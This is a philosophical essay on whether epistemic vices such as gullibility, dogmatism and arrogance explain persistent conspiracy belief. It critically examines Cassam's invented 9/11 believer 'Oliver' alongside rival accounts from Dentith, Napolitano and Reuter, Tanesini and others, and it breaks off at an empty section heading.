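# Conspiracy belief and epistemic vice: intellectual arrogance, dogmatism and resistance to expert correction

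## Conspiracy theories, intellectual character and the question of persistence

A conspiracy theory, in the broadest sense, explains an event by citing a group of people acting together in secret. Some conspiracy theories keep their followers long after experts have answered them, and scholars disagree about why. Several philosophers point to the followers' intellectual character, meaning their habits of seeking and weighing evidence. They argue that people hold on to such theories because of epistemic vices, which are intellectual failings, such as gullibility or dogmatism, that get in the way of knowledge and reflect badly on the person who has them.

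In *Vice Epistemology*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2016) illustrates the idea with an invented character, Oliver, who spends much of his spare time reading about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and regards himself as something of an expert on them. Oliver believes that al-Qaeda did not carry out the attacks and that government agents brought down the World Trade Center with explosives planted beforehand. He argues that aircraft could not have brought the towers down, citing a proof he read on a conspiracy website, and that explosive residue in the debris points to a controlled demolition. Cassam replies that the debris contained no such residue and that reputable studies have shown that the aircraft impacts could have caused the collapse.

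Oliver nevertheless inquires actively, reading books and studying video footage, and Cassam grants that he wants to know the truth. However, he trusts conspiracy websites, talk radio and a small circle of like-minded friends but distrusts specialists. He likes to answer well-informed rebuttals with "They would say that wouldn't they?", and he counts them as further evidence of the plot. Cassam uses this case to argue that Oliver's character explains his belief better than his reasons do. Since Oliver is fictional, the case illustrates this account but cannot confirm it.

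### Two meanings of "conspiracy theory"

How well Oliver represents conspiracy theorists in general depends on what counts as a conspiracy theory. Philosophers have mostly preferred a minimal definition, which requires a conspiracy and little else. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Brian Keeley (1999) defined a conspiracy theory as a proposed explanation of a historical event that cites "the significant causal agency of a relatively small group of persons" acting in secret. Keeley's conspirators need not be all-powerful, and they act in secret because other people could stop them if they acted openly. Charles Pigden had already proposed something similar in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995), where a conspiracy is a group's secret plan to influence events, partly by covert action. His later paper *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited* adds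 that the plan need not succeed or stay secret. Brutus and Cassius plotted against Caesar in private and then boasted of the murder in public, but the theory that they had conspired was still a conspiracy theory.

The minimal definition does not imply that a conspiracy theory is false or badly supported. Keeley distinguished a narrower class of "unwarranted" conspiracy theories, which contradict an official or obvious account and have other features, such as a reliance on stray anomalies that the official account leaves unexplained. Keeley also found it harder than expected to separate the unwarranted theories from the rest. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, prosecutors alleged a conspiracy among Timothy McVeigh and two associates, so the official account and its rivals were all conspiracy theories.

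Ordinary speakers often use "conspiracy theory" in a less neutral sense. In one of the five studies in *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Napolitano and Reuter (2021) asked 50 English speakers to name three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Depending on which of three coders sorted the answers, between 66% and 74% of participants gave evaluative conditions, such as "untrue", "far-fetched" or "crazy". Only four people mentioned a conspiracy, though eleven mentioned a cover-up. In another study, Napolitano and Reuter collected 68,640 Reddit comments. Of the 50 adjectives that most often came directly before "conspiracy theory", 25 were negative, with "crazy" the most common. Of the 50 that most often came before "theory" alone, 6 were negative.

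Napolitano and Reuter conclude that about two-thirds of people use "conspiracy theory" evaluatively, for a theory that is epistemically deficient because it lacks adequate evidence or is a poor candidate for knowledge in some other way. The remaining third use it descriptively. These proportions are rough because the survey samples were small and the participants were English speakers who signed up online. Napolitano and Reuter recommend keeping "conspiracy theory" for the epistemically deficient kind and using "conspiratorial explanation" for the neutral kind.

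Watergate is the usual test case. Burglars broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate Building to help President Richard Nixon, the White House tried to conceal its complicity, and the scandal forced Nixon to resign. On the minimal definition, anyone who accepts this history believes a conspiracy theory, as does anyone who thinks al-Qaeda members secretly planned the attacks of 11 September. Pigden infers that every historically and politically literate person is a conspiracy theorist, and he supports this with a dilemma. People who trust the history books and the nightly news believe in many conspiracies, because both are full of them. People who think history and the news are largely fake presumably believe somebody conspired to fake them. The only exceptions are people with no opinion on the matter, whom Pigden calls idiots, in the old Greek sense of people who take little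 interest in public affairs.

This argument refutes the claim that believing a conspiracy theory is a fault as such, but it does not help Oliver. Pigden accepts that some conspiracy theories are silly because of specific defects, such as an impossible or far-fetched plot.

Opponents of the minimal definition think Pigden's conclusion counts against it. They deny that the members of the 9/11 Commission became conspiracy theorists by blaming al-Qaeda, as Cassam reports in his later essay *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* (2023). Napolitano and Reuter found that ordinary usage supports the opponents. They gave 163 participants a version of the Watergate story set in Argentina in the 1980s, in which burglars stole documents from a political party and people soon claimed that the president had ordered the crime and tried to cover it up. The researchers varied whether participants read that the claim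 was true or false, and whether most Argentinians today believed it. Participants mostly called the claim a conspiracy theory when it was false, but mostly declined to when it was true, although it still described a conspiracy by the president.

Napolitano and Reuter report that public acceptance of the claim made no significant difference. That finding is shaky because the test statistic they print, F(1, 159) = 6.10, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, not the printed 0.130. They also found the reverse pattern in a different story, where participants thought "conspiracy theory" a fairly fitting label for the idea that aliens had built an Inca temple, even when the speaker added that everyone at the time had known about it. They admit that some participants may have suspected a cover-up anyway.

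The choice of definition therefore changes what a critic of conspiracy theorists has to prove. On the minimal definition, Watergate shows that not all believers are at fault. On the evaluative definition, every conspiracy theory is poorly supported, but the critic must still show that the people who believe one are at fault. A child who hears from a trusted parent that NASA faked the moon landing believes a bad theory, but may have done nothing wrong in trusting the parent.

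Some of the philosophical dispute comes from this difference in definition. Particularists say we must judge conspiracy theories one by one, while generalists say we may distrust them as a class. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that, as the dispute stands, both sides are right, given what each means by "conspiracy theory". Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out in *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?* that a generalist who uses the term only for theories with some further defect does not have to call belief in Watergate or the al-Qaeda plot irrational. The minimal sense is the safer starting point for a question about believers' faults, because it leaves open whether any particular believer is at fault. The relevant believers are then those who, like Oliver, keep holding a conspiracy theory when the evidence is heavily against it.

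### Judging the believer as well as the belief

Virtue epistemology supplies the missing step from judging a theory to be bad to judging the person who believes it. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and justified belief, and much of it asks whether a particular belief is true, what supports it, and whether it amounts to knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, virtue epistemologists treat people and communities as the main objects of evaluation, and they explain the merits of a belief by the qualities of the believer, for instance by asking whether the belief came from hastiness or from excellent eyesight.

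The movement in its present form began with Ernest Sosa's work in the early 1980s. Sosa compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots with skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, or belief that is true because the believer is competent. If Oliver believed in a real plot because a usually unreliable website happened to be right, his belief would be accurate but not apt, so he would not know that the plot was real.

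Virtue epistemologists disagree about what counts as an intellectual virtue. Reliabilists include faculties that dependably lead to truth, such as good perception and memory. Responsibilists, among them Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet and Linda Zagzebski, mean cultivated character traits, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness. A reliabilist would ask whether Oliver's way of choosing sources usually yields true beliefs, while a responsibilist would ask what sort of inquirer he is. Critics of the division see no need to choose, since good eyesight and open-mindedness both help people find things out.

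Philosophers who blame conspiracy belief on vice draw mostly on the responsibilist side of virtue epistemology. In the 3:AM Magazine interview *Vices of the mind*, Cassam describes an epistemic vice as a personal intellectual failing, usually something like a character trait or an attitude. Attributing a vice to someone can evaluate him as an inquirer or explain his beliefs, and the two are easy to confuse. Even if it is fair to call Oliver dogmatic, the causal claim that he still believes in the inside job *because* he is dogmatic could be false. A dogmatic man may hold a particular belief for ordinary reasons, such as that everyone he knows holds it.

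### Three kinds of persistence

The causal claim also needs to specify what it is meant to explain. The question of why conspiracy theories persist may be about why a person adopts one, why the person keeps it after correction, or why the theory survives in a population. These questions can have different answers.

Oliver adopted his view from websites, radio and friends, but other believers describe quite different beginnings, some of which Munro collects in *Conspiracy Theories, Epistemic Self-Identity, and Epistemic Territory*. One person at a 2017 flat-Earth conference recalled that the horizon had always looked flat from the beach and from aeroplane windows. Some parents became convinced that vaccines are harmful when their child fell ill soon after a vaccination. In the twentieth century, some Canadians wrote to their government about unidentified flying objects they believed they had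 seen, and concluded that a cover-up was under way when officials dismissed their reports. Munro allows that other influences, such as other believers' testimony, probably also played a part. Even so, a parent who links an injection to an illness that followed it has made a common mistake about cause and effect, which requires no unusual defect of character.

Intellectual character looks more promising as an explanation of why people keep a belief after correction than of why they acquire it. Two parents might draw the same wrong conclusion about a vaccine and hear the same explanation from the same doctor, after which one drops the belief and the other decides that the doctor is part of the conspiracy. Since both started with the same belief and heard the same correction, a difference in character might explain their different responses. But the parent who keeps the belief may instead have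 had bad experiences with doctors, or may stand to lose friends by giving it up. The vices on Cassam's list also divide roughly into those that bear on acquiring beliefs and those that bear on keeping them. Gullibility helps to explain how Oliver came by his sources, while his readiness to discount experts bears on what he does when they contradict him.

How long a conspiracy theory survives in a population depends on how many people take it up as well as on how firmly each believer holds it. Suppose that 10,000 people take up a theory each year and hold it for two years on average. As long as newcomers keep arriving at that rate, the theory will have about 20,000 believers at any time, even if they all readily give it up once somebody explains the mistake. Halving the number of newcomers would reduce the number of believers as much as halving the time each one stays. A theory can also outlive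 all its original believers. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a 1903 forgery that purports to record a Jewish plan for world domination, served to justify massacres during the Russian civil war and became part of Nazi ideology. In a 2023 essay, Cassam finds echoes of it in QAnon, the theory that leading Democrats and Hollywood stars abuse children and harvest their blood. In a 2021 NPR/Ipsos poll, 17% of Americans endorsed QAnon's central claims and another 37% were unsure whether they were completely false. No individual's stubbornness can account for a story that lasts well over a century, because people have to keep telling it and each generation has to find some use for it.

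A study that measures people only once, and finds more arrogance or dogmatism among believers than among others, cannot by itself show what the trait explains. The trait might have drawn people to the theory, or kept them believing it after others had stopped.

### The vice explanation and its rivals

Vice explanations of conspiracy belief mainly concern why it persists. On this account, some believers keep a conspiracy theory after experts present good evidence against it because of faults in their intellectual character. Arrogant believers treat their own judgement as superior and other people's objections as beneath them. Overconfident believers are surer of their grasp of the subject than their record warrants, so they see no need for help. Dogmatic believers do not take the contrary evidence seriously, and contempt for experts leads them to dismiss testimony that might have changed their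 minds. Vice explanations cite these failings rather than the reasons the believer would give, though the failings may also explain why those reasons seem good to the believer.

The most direct rival to the vice explanation holds that many believers respond passably well to the evidence they have, and that the trouble lies in the evidence or its sources. Psychologists instead appeal to people's needs, mistrust of institutions, group identities, or a conspiracy mentality, which is a general tendency to explain events by conspiracies. A third group of writers looks to politics and to the people who gain when a theory spreads. Cassam has moved towards this last position. In a 2015 article in *Aeon*, Cassam attributed conspiracy theories to bad thinking and the character traits that produce it. In *Conspiracy Theories*, Cassam (2019) described such theories as basically a form of political propaganda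 and called the intellectual character of conspiracy theorists "a side issue".

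## The argument that bad character explains conspiracy belief

Cassam now regards the intellectual character of conspiracy theorists as a side issue, but his 2016 argument about Oliver is still the most explicit case for a vice explanation. Cassam presents it informally, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Oliver's reasons for believing that 9/11 was an inside job are bad.
2. Citing those reasons does not satisfactorily explain why he believes it.
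3. They strike him as good reasons only because he is gullible, cynical and prejudiced.
4. His character therefore explains his belief.

On this account, Oliver's character influences his belief through his reasons. He thinks explosives must have brought the towers down because he thinks aircraft could not have, and he thinks that because he is cynical about the official studies of the buildings. Cassam argues that Oliver would not have had this reason if he had trusted those studies. Oliver would never cite his own cynicism as a reason for his belief, but it explains why he treats an article on a conspiracy website as proof.

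### What bad reasons leave unexplained

Some critics argue that real 9/11 sceptics have better reasons than Oliver's. In *The Problem of Conspiracism*, Dentith (2017) cites Richard Gage, a prominent advocate of the controlled-demolition theory, whose arguments are detailed enough that finding a fault in them takes close inspection. According to a blog post, *Cassam on Conspiracy-Theory Thinking* (2015), the average believer in a 9/11 plot knows far more genuine evidence about the collapse than the average disbeliever, because few other people look into the details. The blogger gives no figures, but the claim is plausible.

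Neither point justifies the belief. Someone can know many facts about steel and dust and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, and Cassam claims that investigators have answered the arguments. But the objection does change what needs explaining. If only an engineer could spot the flaw in Gage's case, a layman who misses it has made an ordinary mistake. His fault, if any, is trusting Gage over the engineers who disagree.

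A bad reason can also explain a belief completely. Suppose a traveller thinks her train leaves at ten because she read the Sunday timetable on a Saturday. Anyone who learns this understands her belief without asking about her character. Cassam thinks strange beliefs are different, and that a man's reasons for thinking NASA faked the moon landing would be unlikely to satisfy us. The difference seems to be that the traveller would change her mind once shown the right page, while Oliver has heard the rebuttals and has not changed his. His reasons may explain how he came by the belief, but they do much less to explain why he still has it.

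Even then, something other than character may explain the belief. Cassam mentions the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who traces many questionable beliefs to limits in how people process information, not simply to stupidity or gullibility. Gilovich's example is the "hot hand" in basketball, the idea that a player's success breeds more success. He thinks people believe this because they don't know what chance sequences look like. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Keith Harris. Harris allows that conspiracy theorists can show intellectual virtues, such as doing their own research and learning a topic thoroughly, but thinks they are prone to a mistake about probability. Roughly, they reject an account because some detail would be unlikely if it were true, even though true accounts of complicated events are full of unlikely details.

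Cassam accepts that many factors help explain strange beliefs, and says that intellectual character is a significant one. This claim is weaker than the claim that Oliver's reasons impress him *only* because of his vices, and much easier to defend.

### Gullible and suspicious at once

Gullibility is an odd vice to attribute to people who reject what the government, engineers and newspapers tell them. *Cassam on Conspiracy-Theory Thinking* points out that a gullible person should be easy to dupe on any subject, whereas most conspiracy theorists believe only a certain family of conspiracy theories. The blogger knows of no evidence that they fall for other things more often than anyone else does. The post suggests three better candidates: excessive suspicion of authority, overconfidence in one's own ability to form hypotheses, and unwillingness to dismiss stray details as noise. These traits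 fit the way people build conspiracy theories, by rejecting an explanation that most others accept on trust and assembling an elaborate alternative from small details.

Cassam answers that Oliver is both gullible and cynical, but towards different people. Cassam borrows the philosopher Miranda Fricker's phrase "prejudicial dysfunction" for the habit of giving some speakers more credibility than they deserve and others less. Gullibility and cynicism are opposite failings, and Oliver lacks the discernment that lies between them.

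This makes Oliver a coherent character, but it weakens the explanation. If "gullible" means only that he believes unreliable websites, and "cynical" means only that he disbelieves reliable engineers, then citing these vices just restates the facts Cassam set out to explain. Oliver's gullibility can explain something only if it also appears in other situations, such as when he deals with salesmen. Cassam suggests that Oliver may be easy to con in general, but only tentatively, with a "perhaps".

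The blogger also argues in the same post that most people reject conspiracy theories without looking at the evidence, so someone who calls Oliver closed-minded is often more closed-minded than he is. Cassam replies that someone who dismisses conspiracy websites gives them the credit they deserve, while Oliver's sense of what deserves credit is badly skewed. On this view, two people may be equally quick to dismiss each other's sources, though only one of them has a vice. That is reasonable in the case of 9/11, where the facts are clear. But it means that an observer has to know which sources are reliable before deciding whose character is at fault, so a finding of vice cannot help to settle a live dispute about the facts.

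### An invented believer

Dentith's main complaint is that Cassam made Oliver up. Cassam introduces him as a "concrete example" but gives no evidence that he is typical even of people who think 9/11 was an inside job. Dentith says that people like Oliver may well exist, but that it would be more accurate to call them gullible people who just happen to be conspiracy theorists. In the 2023 paper, Dentith adds that whatever Oliver believes is irrational because Cassam has stipulated that it is.

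Parts of this criticism are unfair. Dentith says that by 2016 Cassam had removed everything resembling a virtue from Oliver, including his research, and presented him as someone with no arguments, but the Oliver of 2016 still does research and argues for his belief. Dentith also wants Cassam to speak only of *some* conspiracy theorists. Cassam comes close to this at the start of the paper, where he says it is "sometimes appropriate" to explain questionable beliefs by intellectual vices.

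The main complaint still holds after these corrections. Cassam anticipates it and cites psychological research on real believers in response. Dentith objects that Cassam could have designed Oliver to match that research, in which case the match would confirm nothing. A better test would measure vices in real people. Meyer (2019), in *Fake News, Conspiracy, and Intellectual Vice*, interprets one such survey, of 975 Americans, as support for Cassam.

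Cassam's 2019 book *Vices of the Mind* relies much more on real events. Tanesini (2020) notes in a review, *Vices of the Mind, by Quassim Cassam*, that each chapter opens with a political episode, one of which concerns a journalist gullible enough to believe he had acquired Hitler's diaries. Cassam gave Marshall two more examples in the interview *Vices of the Mind*: the arrogance of senior members of the Bush administration, which led to disastrous errors in planning the invasion of Iraq, and the closed-mindedness of Israeli intelligence analysts, who ignored strong evidence of the coming Egyptian and Syrian attack in 1973. These cases make it credible that vices sometimes explain serious failures of knowledge. But none of the three failures was belief in a conspiracy theory, so they do not show that vices explain beliefs like Oliver's.

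Dentith also objects that bad character in the people who believe a theory is no evidence against the theory. Someone might believe that George W. Bush and Tony Blair used disinformation to justify invading Iraq simply because he hates them both. In Dentith's view this man would be right, though for a bad reason. Cassam can accept the objection, because he takes the evidence to have refuted Oliver's theory before he asks about Oliver's character.

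### What makes a trait a vice

Even if Oliver's traits do cause his belief, calling them vices is a further judgement, and philosophers disagree about what justifies it. In 2016, Cassam proposed that intellectual vices are character traits that "impede effective and responsible inquiry". Effective inquiry tends to produce knowledge. Responsible inquiry follows the evidence and takes due care, and Cassam compares it to responsible driving, which requires knowledge, skill and the right attitude. Gullibility makes Oliver a less effective inquirer because it leads him to unreliable sources, while negligence also makes him an irresponsible one.

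This test differs from the philosopher Julia Driver's. According to Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, Driver counts a character trait as an intellectual vice if it systematically produces mostly false beliefs in the particular world where people have the trait.

James Montmarquet devised a thought experiment that poses a problem for such views. An evil demon has secretly arranged the world so that people best reach the truth by being what we would call intellectually vicious. Cassam imagines two brothers living there, the careful, thorough Galileo and the lazy, closed-minded Schmalileo. In this world, when the evidence strongly suggests that something is false, it is usually true, so Schmalileo, who ignores evidence, is right more often than Galileo. Driver's approach seems to imply that Schmalileo's laziness is a virtue there. Montmarquet thinks this is plainly wrong, and concludes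 that leading people to the truth cannot be what makes a trait a virtue.

Cassam agrees that Schmalileo still has vices. He argues that ignoring strong evidence is irresponsible even when the evidence is misleading, and that Schmalileo is also ineffective because his true beliefs are unjustified and so are not knowledge. Galileo's beliefs are false, so he does not gain knowledge either, but Cassam blames the demon for that, not Galileo's carefulness.

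Cassam later dropped this test. By 2019 he held a view he calls obstructivism, which defines an epistemic vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically makes it harder for people to gain, keep or share knowledge, and for which the person who has it deserves blame or at least criticism. Dolin suspects that Cassam gave up the earlier version because it was hard to define responsible inquiry without describing it as inquiry that shows intellectual virtue, which would make the definition circular. As Dolin explains the newer view, a vice can obstruct knowledge by making people too unsure of something to believe it, making their beliefs less likely to be true, or leaving their true beliefs unjustified.

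The change makes the demon world harder to handle. For Cassam, a belief is now justified only if it has a reliable basis and the person holds it reasonably. In the demon world, each brother meets only one of these conditions. Schmalileo's habits reliably produce true beliefs, but he has no good reason to trust them, while Galileo's habits are reasonable but unreliable. Thoroughness then obstructs knowledge in that world as systematically as laziness does. An obstructivist could reply that only ordinary circumstances count, which is how Tanesini states the view, or that Galileo is not a vicious inquirer because he deserves no criticism. But the second reply assumes a judgement about Galileo that a theory of vice ought to explain.

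Cassam also considers a more realistic case. The journalist Louis Heren suggested that when a politician confides something to a reporter, the reporter should first ask, "Why is this lying bastard lying to me?" The maxim looks like a prejudice, but it probably protected Heren from a good deal of deception, and if it did, a vice helped him gain knowledge.

Cassam's response depends on where the suspicion comes from. If Heren had learned from long experience that politicians lie, his maxim was a rule of thumb based on evidence, not a prejudice. Someone without that experience who disbelieves politicians merely because he dislikes them is prejudiced, but his prejudice gives him no knowledge. Even when a politician is lying, he has no good reason to think so, and he fails to recognize when one is telling the truth. Cassam treats other apparent counterexamples the same way, arguing either that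 the vice does not lead to knowledge or that the trait that does is not the vice in question.

This strategy may be too effective, because it leaves little room for any case to count against the theory. It also makes Oliver harder to judge. His favourite reply to experts, "They would say that wouldn't they?", is much the same as Heren's maxim, but he aims it at engineers and official investigators. By Cassam's own reasoning, the reply expresses a vice only if Oliver lacks the kind of experience that would justify it. Cassam can stipulate that Oliver's cynicism is unwarranted because he invented Oliver, but with a real believer we would have to find out whether experience justified the cynicism.

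### Bad effects or bad motives

Other philosophers think the fault lies in what the vicious person wants. Linda Zagzebski holds that the intellectual virtues rest on a motivation for knowledge, which suggests that the vices involve a lack of that motivation. Heather Battaly includes "wanting to believe what is easiest" among the motives that make intellectual vices bad. This approach handles the demon world easily, because Schmalileo is lazy about the truth in any world and Galileo is not. It also gives a sensible answer about Heren, who wanted to avoid being fooled.

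Cassam uses Oliver as a counterexample to the view that bad inquirers must have bad motives. Oliver wants to know what happened on 11 September, and he spends his evenings on the subject, so he is hardly avoiding effort. His motives seem fine, but the way he investigates makes him a bad inquirer.

Tanesini replies that people often do not know their own motives. Someone who knew they believed something for disreputable motives would find the belief hard to keep, so people are under pressure to explain such motives away. Philosophers looking for the motive behind a vice should therefore ask what makes sense of the behaviour, not how the person would defend it. An arrogant man may sincerely say that he cares about the truth, but his bullying of people who know more than he does makes better sense if he mainly wants to be superior to them. Tanesini thinks that gullible people also have a bad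 motive, the desire to believe what others tell them.

A hidden motive could fit Oliver. He regards himself as something of an expert, and he may value that more than being right. But the motive Tanesini assigns to gullible people fits him badly, because he wants to believe only a few of the people who tell him things. Hidden motives are also hard to establish. If Oliver's behaviour is the only evidence for the motive, the motive is no better supported than the vice.

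Obstructivism also has trouble explaining why some overconfidence is a vice. Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Epistemic Vices*, describe a person who always believes what the evidence favours but does so far too confidently, so that even weak evidence leaves him firmly convinced. His overconfidence looks like a vice, yet it doesn't deprive him of any knowledge, because he still has knowledge whenever his evidence is good enough for it and had none to lose when it isn't. Beatson and colleagues suggest widening obstructivism to cover other aims, such as responding properly to one's evidence. Applied to conspiracy theories, the wider view would count the leap from "this detail is odd" to "the government did it" as a fault, even if the government had done it.

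Dolin thinks that a wider version would still be wrong, because some vices do not obstruct knowledge. A person devoted to celebrity gossip may learn a huge number of truths from reliable sources while neglecting things that matter, such as his own health. Cassam could reply that vices obstruct *valuable* knowledge, so Dolin turns to people who can do nothing to learn what they want to know. One has to wait for information and gets angry at the delay. Another realises that he can never know some things and stops caring about them. Dolin thinks their impatience and lack of wonder deserve some criticism, even though there is no knowledge within reach to obstruct.

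These last cases do not seem to refute Cassam. Obstructivism concerns what a trait does systematically, and as Cassam told Marshall, "systematically" does not mean "invariably". Dolin concedes that impatience can get in the way of knowledge on other occasions. So impatience could be a vice because of what it usually does, even if it does not get in the way of knowledge in a waiting room.

Dolin's other argument is stronger. It concerns people whose traits obstruct knowledge but who have done nothing to deserve criticism. One grew up among domineering know-it-alls, tried to become humble, and overcorrected, so he now gives up his beliefs too easily. Another was taught at home or at church to believe obediently. He has started to think for himself, but he never learned how to gather or weigh evidence, so most of his conclusions are unjustified. Dolin finds something innocent about both, since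 they are trying to be good thinkers and need gentle guidance more than censure.

Cassam's definition does not strictly count these people as vicious, because it requires that a vice deserve criticism. Dolin thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since a vice deserves criticism because it is bad. A theory that says traits are bad because they obstruct knowledge should therefore explain why these traits deserve no criticism. A motive-based theory can explain this easily, because both people want the right things. Dolin suggests only that a trait may be a vice because of either its effects or the motives behind it.

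Dolin does not discuss conspiracy theorists here, but the second of these people could easily be one. A conspiracy website might win over somebody who has just escaped a dogmatic upbringing, is determined never again to believe something because an authority says so, and cannot yet tell a good argument from a bad one. His habits would explain his belief as well as Oliver's habits explain Oliver's. Whether his habits are vices depends on which theory of vice is right, so a trait can explain a conspiracy belief without being a vice. Cassam has since urged philosophers to look at people's motives before accusing them of vice, which, as Dolin points out, is strange advice from someone who thinks that motives do not make a trait a vice.

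### Circumstances and consistency

Situationists hold, roughly, that circumstances explain how people behave in a new situation much better than character does. Mark Alfano's *Expanding the Situationist Challenge to Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012) applies this view to virtue epistemology and presents three claims that cannot all be true: many people know quite a lot; knowledge is true belief that people gain and keep by exercising intellectual virtue; and most people lack the character traits that responsibilists count as intellectual virtues. Alfano thinks we should keep the first claim, and uses psychological experiments to argue for the third. He concludes that responsibilists must revise their theory or give it up. The experiments, as Cassam reports them, suggest that people reason more creatively and flexibly after they have received sweets, solved anagrams or watched a comedy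 film, and that smells, background sounds and the weather affect how people think.

It is debatable how much the experiments prove. In *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, Axtell argues that the selected studies do not strongly support Alfano's generalisations. Alfano's later chapter *Epistemic situationism* (2017) ends by reflecting on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results in psychology do not hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments.

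Cassam has a different reply. He allows that curiosity and creativity may be rare, because they are ideals that few people reach. But he finds it hard to believe that gullibility and closed-mindedness are rare, and the gullibility of people like Oliver does not change from day to day. He adds that the psychological research on conspiracy theories gives situationists little support. Circumstances do affect belief, and people who have come across more 9/11 conspiracy theories are more likely to believe them. But this effect is unsurprising, and situationists are interested in surprising influences.

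This reply is too quick, because an influence can be unsurprising and still explain a great deal. If exposure to conspiracy theories accounted for most of the difference between believers and everyone else, character would explain little of it, however predictable the result. Cassam could answer that character influences what people look for, and Oliver does seek out his websites. To find out how much exposure and character each contribute, researchers would have to compare people of different character who had seen the same material.

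Some sceptics about character argue that if Oliver is really gullible, he should be gullible about everything. Cassam thinks this demands too much consistency. A man who often gives money to homeless people is still generous if he sometimes hurries past. Oliver may likewise compare mortgages sensibly while being hopeless about politics, just as a careful driver can be a careless cook. On Cassam's view, most traits extend beyond a single topic but do not show up everywhere, so he would be surprised if Oliver's thinking were impeccable apart from his conspiracy theories.

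Cassam has since set a stricter standard for most vices. Beatson and colleagues report that, in his 2019 book, he says intellectual character vices generally require high consistency across contexts, so being closed-minded about one subject does not make someone a closed-minded person. Gullibility is an exception, and a gullible person need not be gullible all the time. By the stricter standard, Oliver's refusal to listen about 9/11 does not show that he is closed-minded. It may show only that he thinks in a closed-minded way about 9/11. The book distinguishes the two because a person can think viciously on one occasion without having the matching trait. An explanation that cites his closed-minded *character* would need evidence from the rest of his life.

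### Conspiracy mentality as a vice

Cassam thinks psychologists have found evidence of a general propensity to believe conspiracy theories. In research by Viren Swami and colleagues, the best predictor of belief in one conspiracy theory was belief in others. Another of their studies used an invented theory about the success of the drink Red Bull in Austria, so that nobody could have heard it before. People who believed in paranormal phenomena were more likely to accept it. Martin Bruder and colleagues designed the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, which measures conspiracy mentality without asking about particular theories. They found that conspiracy mentality was related to paranormal belief and paranoid thinking but distinct from both. Cassam concludes that the general propensity is a character trait, and that philosophers might add it to their list of vices.

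This explanation risks being circular. Saying that Oliver believes a conspiracy theory because he is prone to believe conspiracy theories seems no better than saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, as a candidate doctor does in a play by Molière.

Attributing Oliver's belief about 9/11 to a general propensity for conspiracy theories does tell us a little. It implies that the belief does not depend only on what he has read about steel and explosives, and it lets us predict that he will take to the next theory too, perhaps even one about Red Bull. Learning that the opium sent a patient to sleep, and not the wine he drank with it, is informative in the same way. But the propensity does not tell us why he has it or why bad arguments look good to him, which the appeal to vice was meant to explain. The link between one conspiracy belief and another might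 also come from something other than character, such as distrust of the government or a habit of visiting websites that promote several theories at once.

Cassam admits that the research leaves open how people become conspiracy theorists. He hypothesises that conspiracy thinking grows out of deeper vices such as gullibility, prejudice and cynicism, but says the studies did not test this. One of their findings seems to count against it, since Swami's group linked conspiracy thinking to intellectual curiosity, an active imagination and a liking for new ideas, which most people would call virtues. Cassam responds that these qualities become vices when good judgement does not keep them in check. That may be so, but the vice would then be poor judgement, and he cites no measurement of it.

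A readiness to suspect conspiracies may also not always be a vice by Cassam's own tests. The questionnaire measures how easily people suspect a plot, not how often they are wrong. Strong suspicion of officials will produce many false beliefs in a country where they rarely conspire. Where they conspire often, it may lead people to truths that their more trusting neighbours miss, and to knowledge if it rests on experience, as Heren's did. A high score would therefore show an epistemic vice only if the person also handled evidence poorly.

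## Intellectual arrogance and overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence in one's beliefs or abilities that exceeds one's accuracy. Intellectual arrogance is a sense of one's own intellectual superiority or entitlement that distorts how one treats other people's views. Oliver, Cassam's invented believer in a 9/11 plot, regards himself as something of an expert on the attacks. He may simply be overconfident about how much he knows, or he may be arrogant, thinking that his expertise puts him above the engineers who disagree with him and that he need not listen to them. Philosophers have written a good deal about arrogance, while psychologists who study conspiracy belief have more often measured overconfidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

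### Superiority and entitlement

The philosophers Valerie Tiberius and John Walker proposed in 1998 that arrogance consists partly of beliefs. On their account, an arrogant person believes that he is superior to other people and infers that they owe him special deference, and that rules such as politeness apply to them but not to him. He need not be overconfident about his abilities. A brilliant physicist may be right to think that she is cleverer than her students, but that does not entitle her to interrupt them whenever she likes.

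Tanesini (2023, *Intellectual arrogance*) agrees that arrogant people act as if they had special privileges but doubts that they must believe they have them. She thinks a belief should at least be something the person would sincerely assert. Some arrogant people sincerely deny that they are superior to anyone, and sometimes doubt their own abilities, yet still act and feel superior. Many would be offended by the suggestion that they think other people exist to serve them, and she sees no reason to assume they are lying. Tiberius and Walker could answer that people are sometimes wrong about what they believe, and Tanesini has herself argued, against Cassam, that people often do not know their own motives.

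Tanesini thinks that arrogance comes from attitudes, meaning overall evaluations such as likes and dislikes. People form attitudes to meet various needs. Someone who rates his crossword skill to choose a puzzle of the right difficulty needs an accurate rating, while someone who rates it to feel good about himself needs a high one. On Tanesini's account, arrogant people evaluate their own intellects mainly to feel good about themselves, and they protect the flattering result by seeking a status they have no right to. The need to feel good would explain why they often overrate themselves.

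Tanesini distinguishes two forms of arrogance. People with superbia base their self-esteem on being better than others. They treat discussions as contests and humiliate opponents to win, and they get angry easily because other people's success threatens them. People with hubris think of themselves as invulnerable and wholly self-reliant. They are aloof, like Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, and often seem to think that a view must be true because it is theirs. If an engineer corrected two arrogant believers in a 9/11 conspiracy theory, the one with superbia would probably lose his temper, and the one with hubris might pay little attention.

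As evidence, Tanesini cites psychological studies of people whose self-esteem is high but fragile. Such people tend to boast, get angry, and respond to criticism by disparaging the views of people outside their own group. These findings fit her description of arrogance well, but they concern defensive self-esteem, so they are evidence about arrogance only if she is right that arrogance is defensive.

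### Stubborn people who are not arrogant

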